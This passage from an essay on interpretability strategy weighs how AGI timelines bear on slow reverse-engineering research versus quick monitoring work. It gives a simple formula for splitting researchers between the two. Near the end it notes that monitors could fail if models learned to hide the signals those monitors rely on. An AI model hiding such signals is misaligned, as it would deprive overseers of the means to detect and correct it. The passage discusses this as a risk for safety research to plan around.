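and finishes in 2033. The parts that resist automation, perhaps deciding what counts as an explanation or checking thousands of proposed circuits, would then determine the date. Better tests of faithfulness are worth having early for this reason, since agents could otherwise produce false circuits faster than anyone could reject them.

AI that speeds up interpretability research will probably also speed up the development of more capable models, which leaves less time for that research. Automation therefore helps slow research only if it speeds it up more than it speeds up capabilities research.

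Some researchers object to planning around deadlines. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important breakthroughs rarely come from people who can predict how their work will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk. The Newton example also leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Still, basic understanding could be valuable even if it arrives after the first powerful systems, provided those systems don't cause a catastrophe and developers go on to build stronger ones.

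The choice of research therefore depends heavily on AGI forecasts, which vary widely. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, even the fully accelerated programme would finish too late, and interpretability researchers should mostly work on monitors, audits and whatever testbeds improve them. If it arrives in the early 2030s, whether the programme finishes in time depends on how much of the research AI can do. If it arrives in the 2040s, the ten-year programme would finish in time without AI's help, and most of the case for hurrying disappears. Even then, DeepMind's team would want frequent tests against reality, because it thinks feedback speeds up research whatever the deadline.

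### Spreading the bets

Since nobody knows which forecast is right, a field can divide its effort. This makes sense only if each approach has diminishing returns, so that the hundredth researcher on a popular method adds less than the first on a neglected one. Suppose the value of a group grows with the square root of its size, and that slow research is worth a fraction b as much as quick research for a group of the same size, mainly because it may come too late. The best division is then

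slow researchers / quick researchers = b²

With 100 researchers and b at one third, 10 should do slow research. If shorter forecasts reduce b to one tenth, only one should. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why two people can both favour a mixed portfolio and disagree tenfold about how much slow research it should include.

DeepMind's advice is about what the next researcher to join the field should work on, and it is based on the belief that most of the field still prefers curiosity-driven work. The team admits that it is hard to tell whether too many people are attempting full reverse-engineering, and there may well be fewer since Anthropic changed its priorities. As people leave slow research, the case for adding one more person to it gets stronger, even if everyone who left had good reasons.

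A mixed portfolio also protects the field better if its parts would fail for different reasons. Monitors and steering vectors could all fail together if models learned to hide the signals these methods depend on, while an attempt at full understanding is more likely to fail because it is slow or the networks are too complicated. That is a good reason for some researchers to keep working on full understanding, but not necessarily on weight-sparse models. They can now pursue the same goal by studying neurons in large dense models or splitting up those models' weights, so sparse training also competes with other slow research for support.
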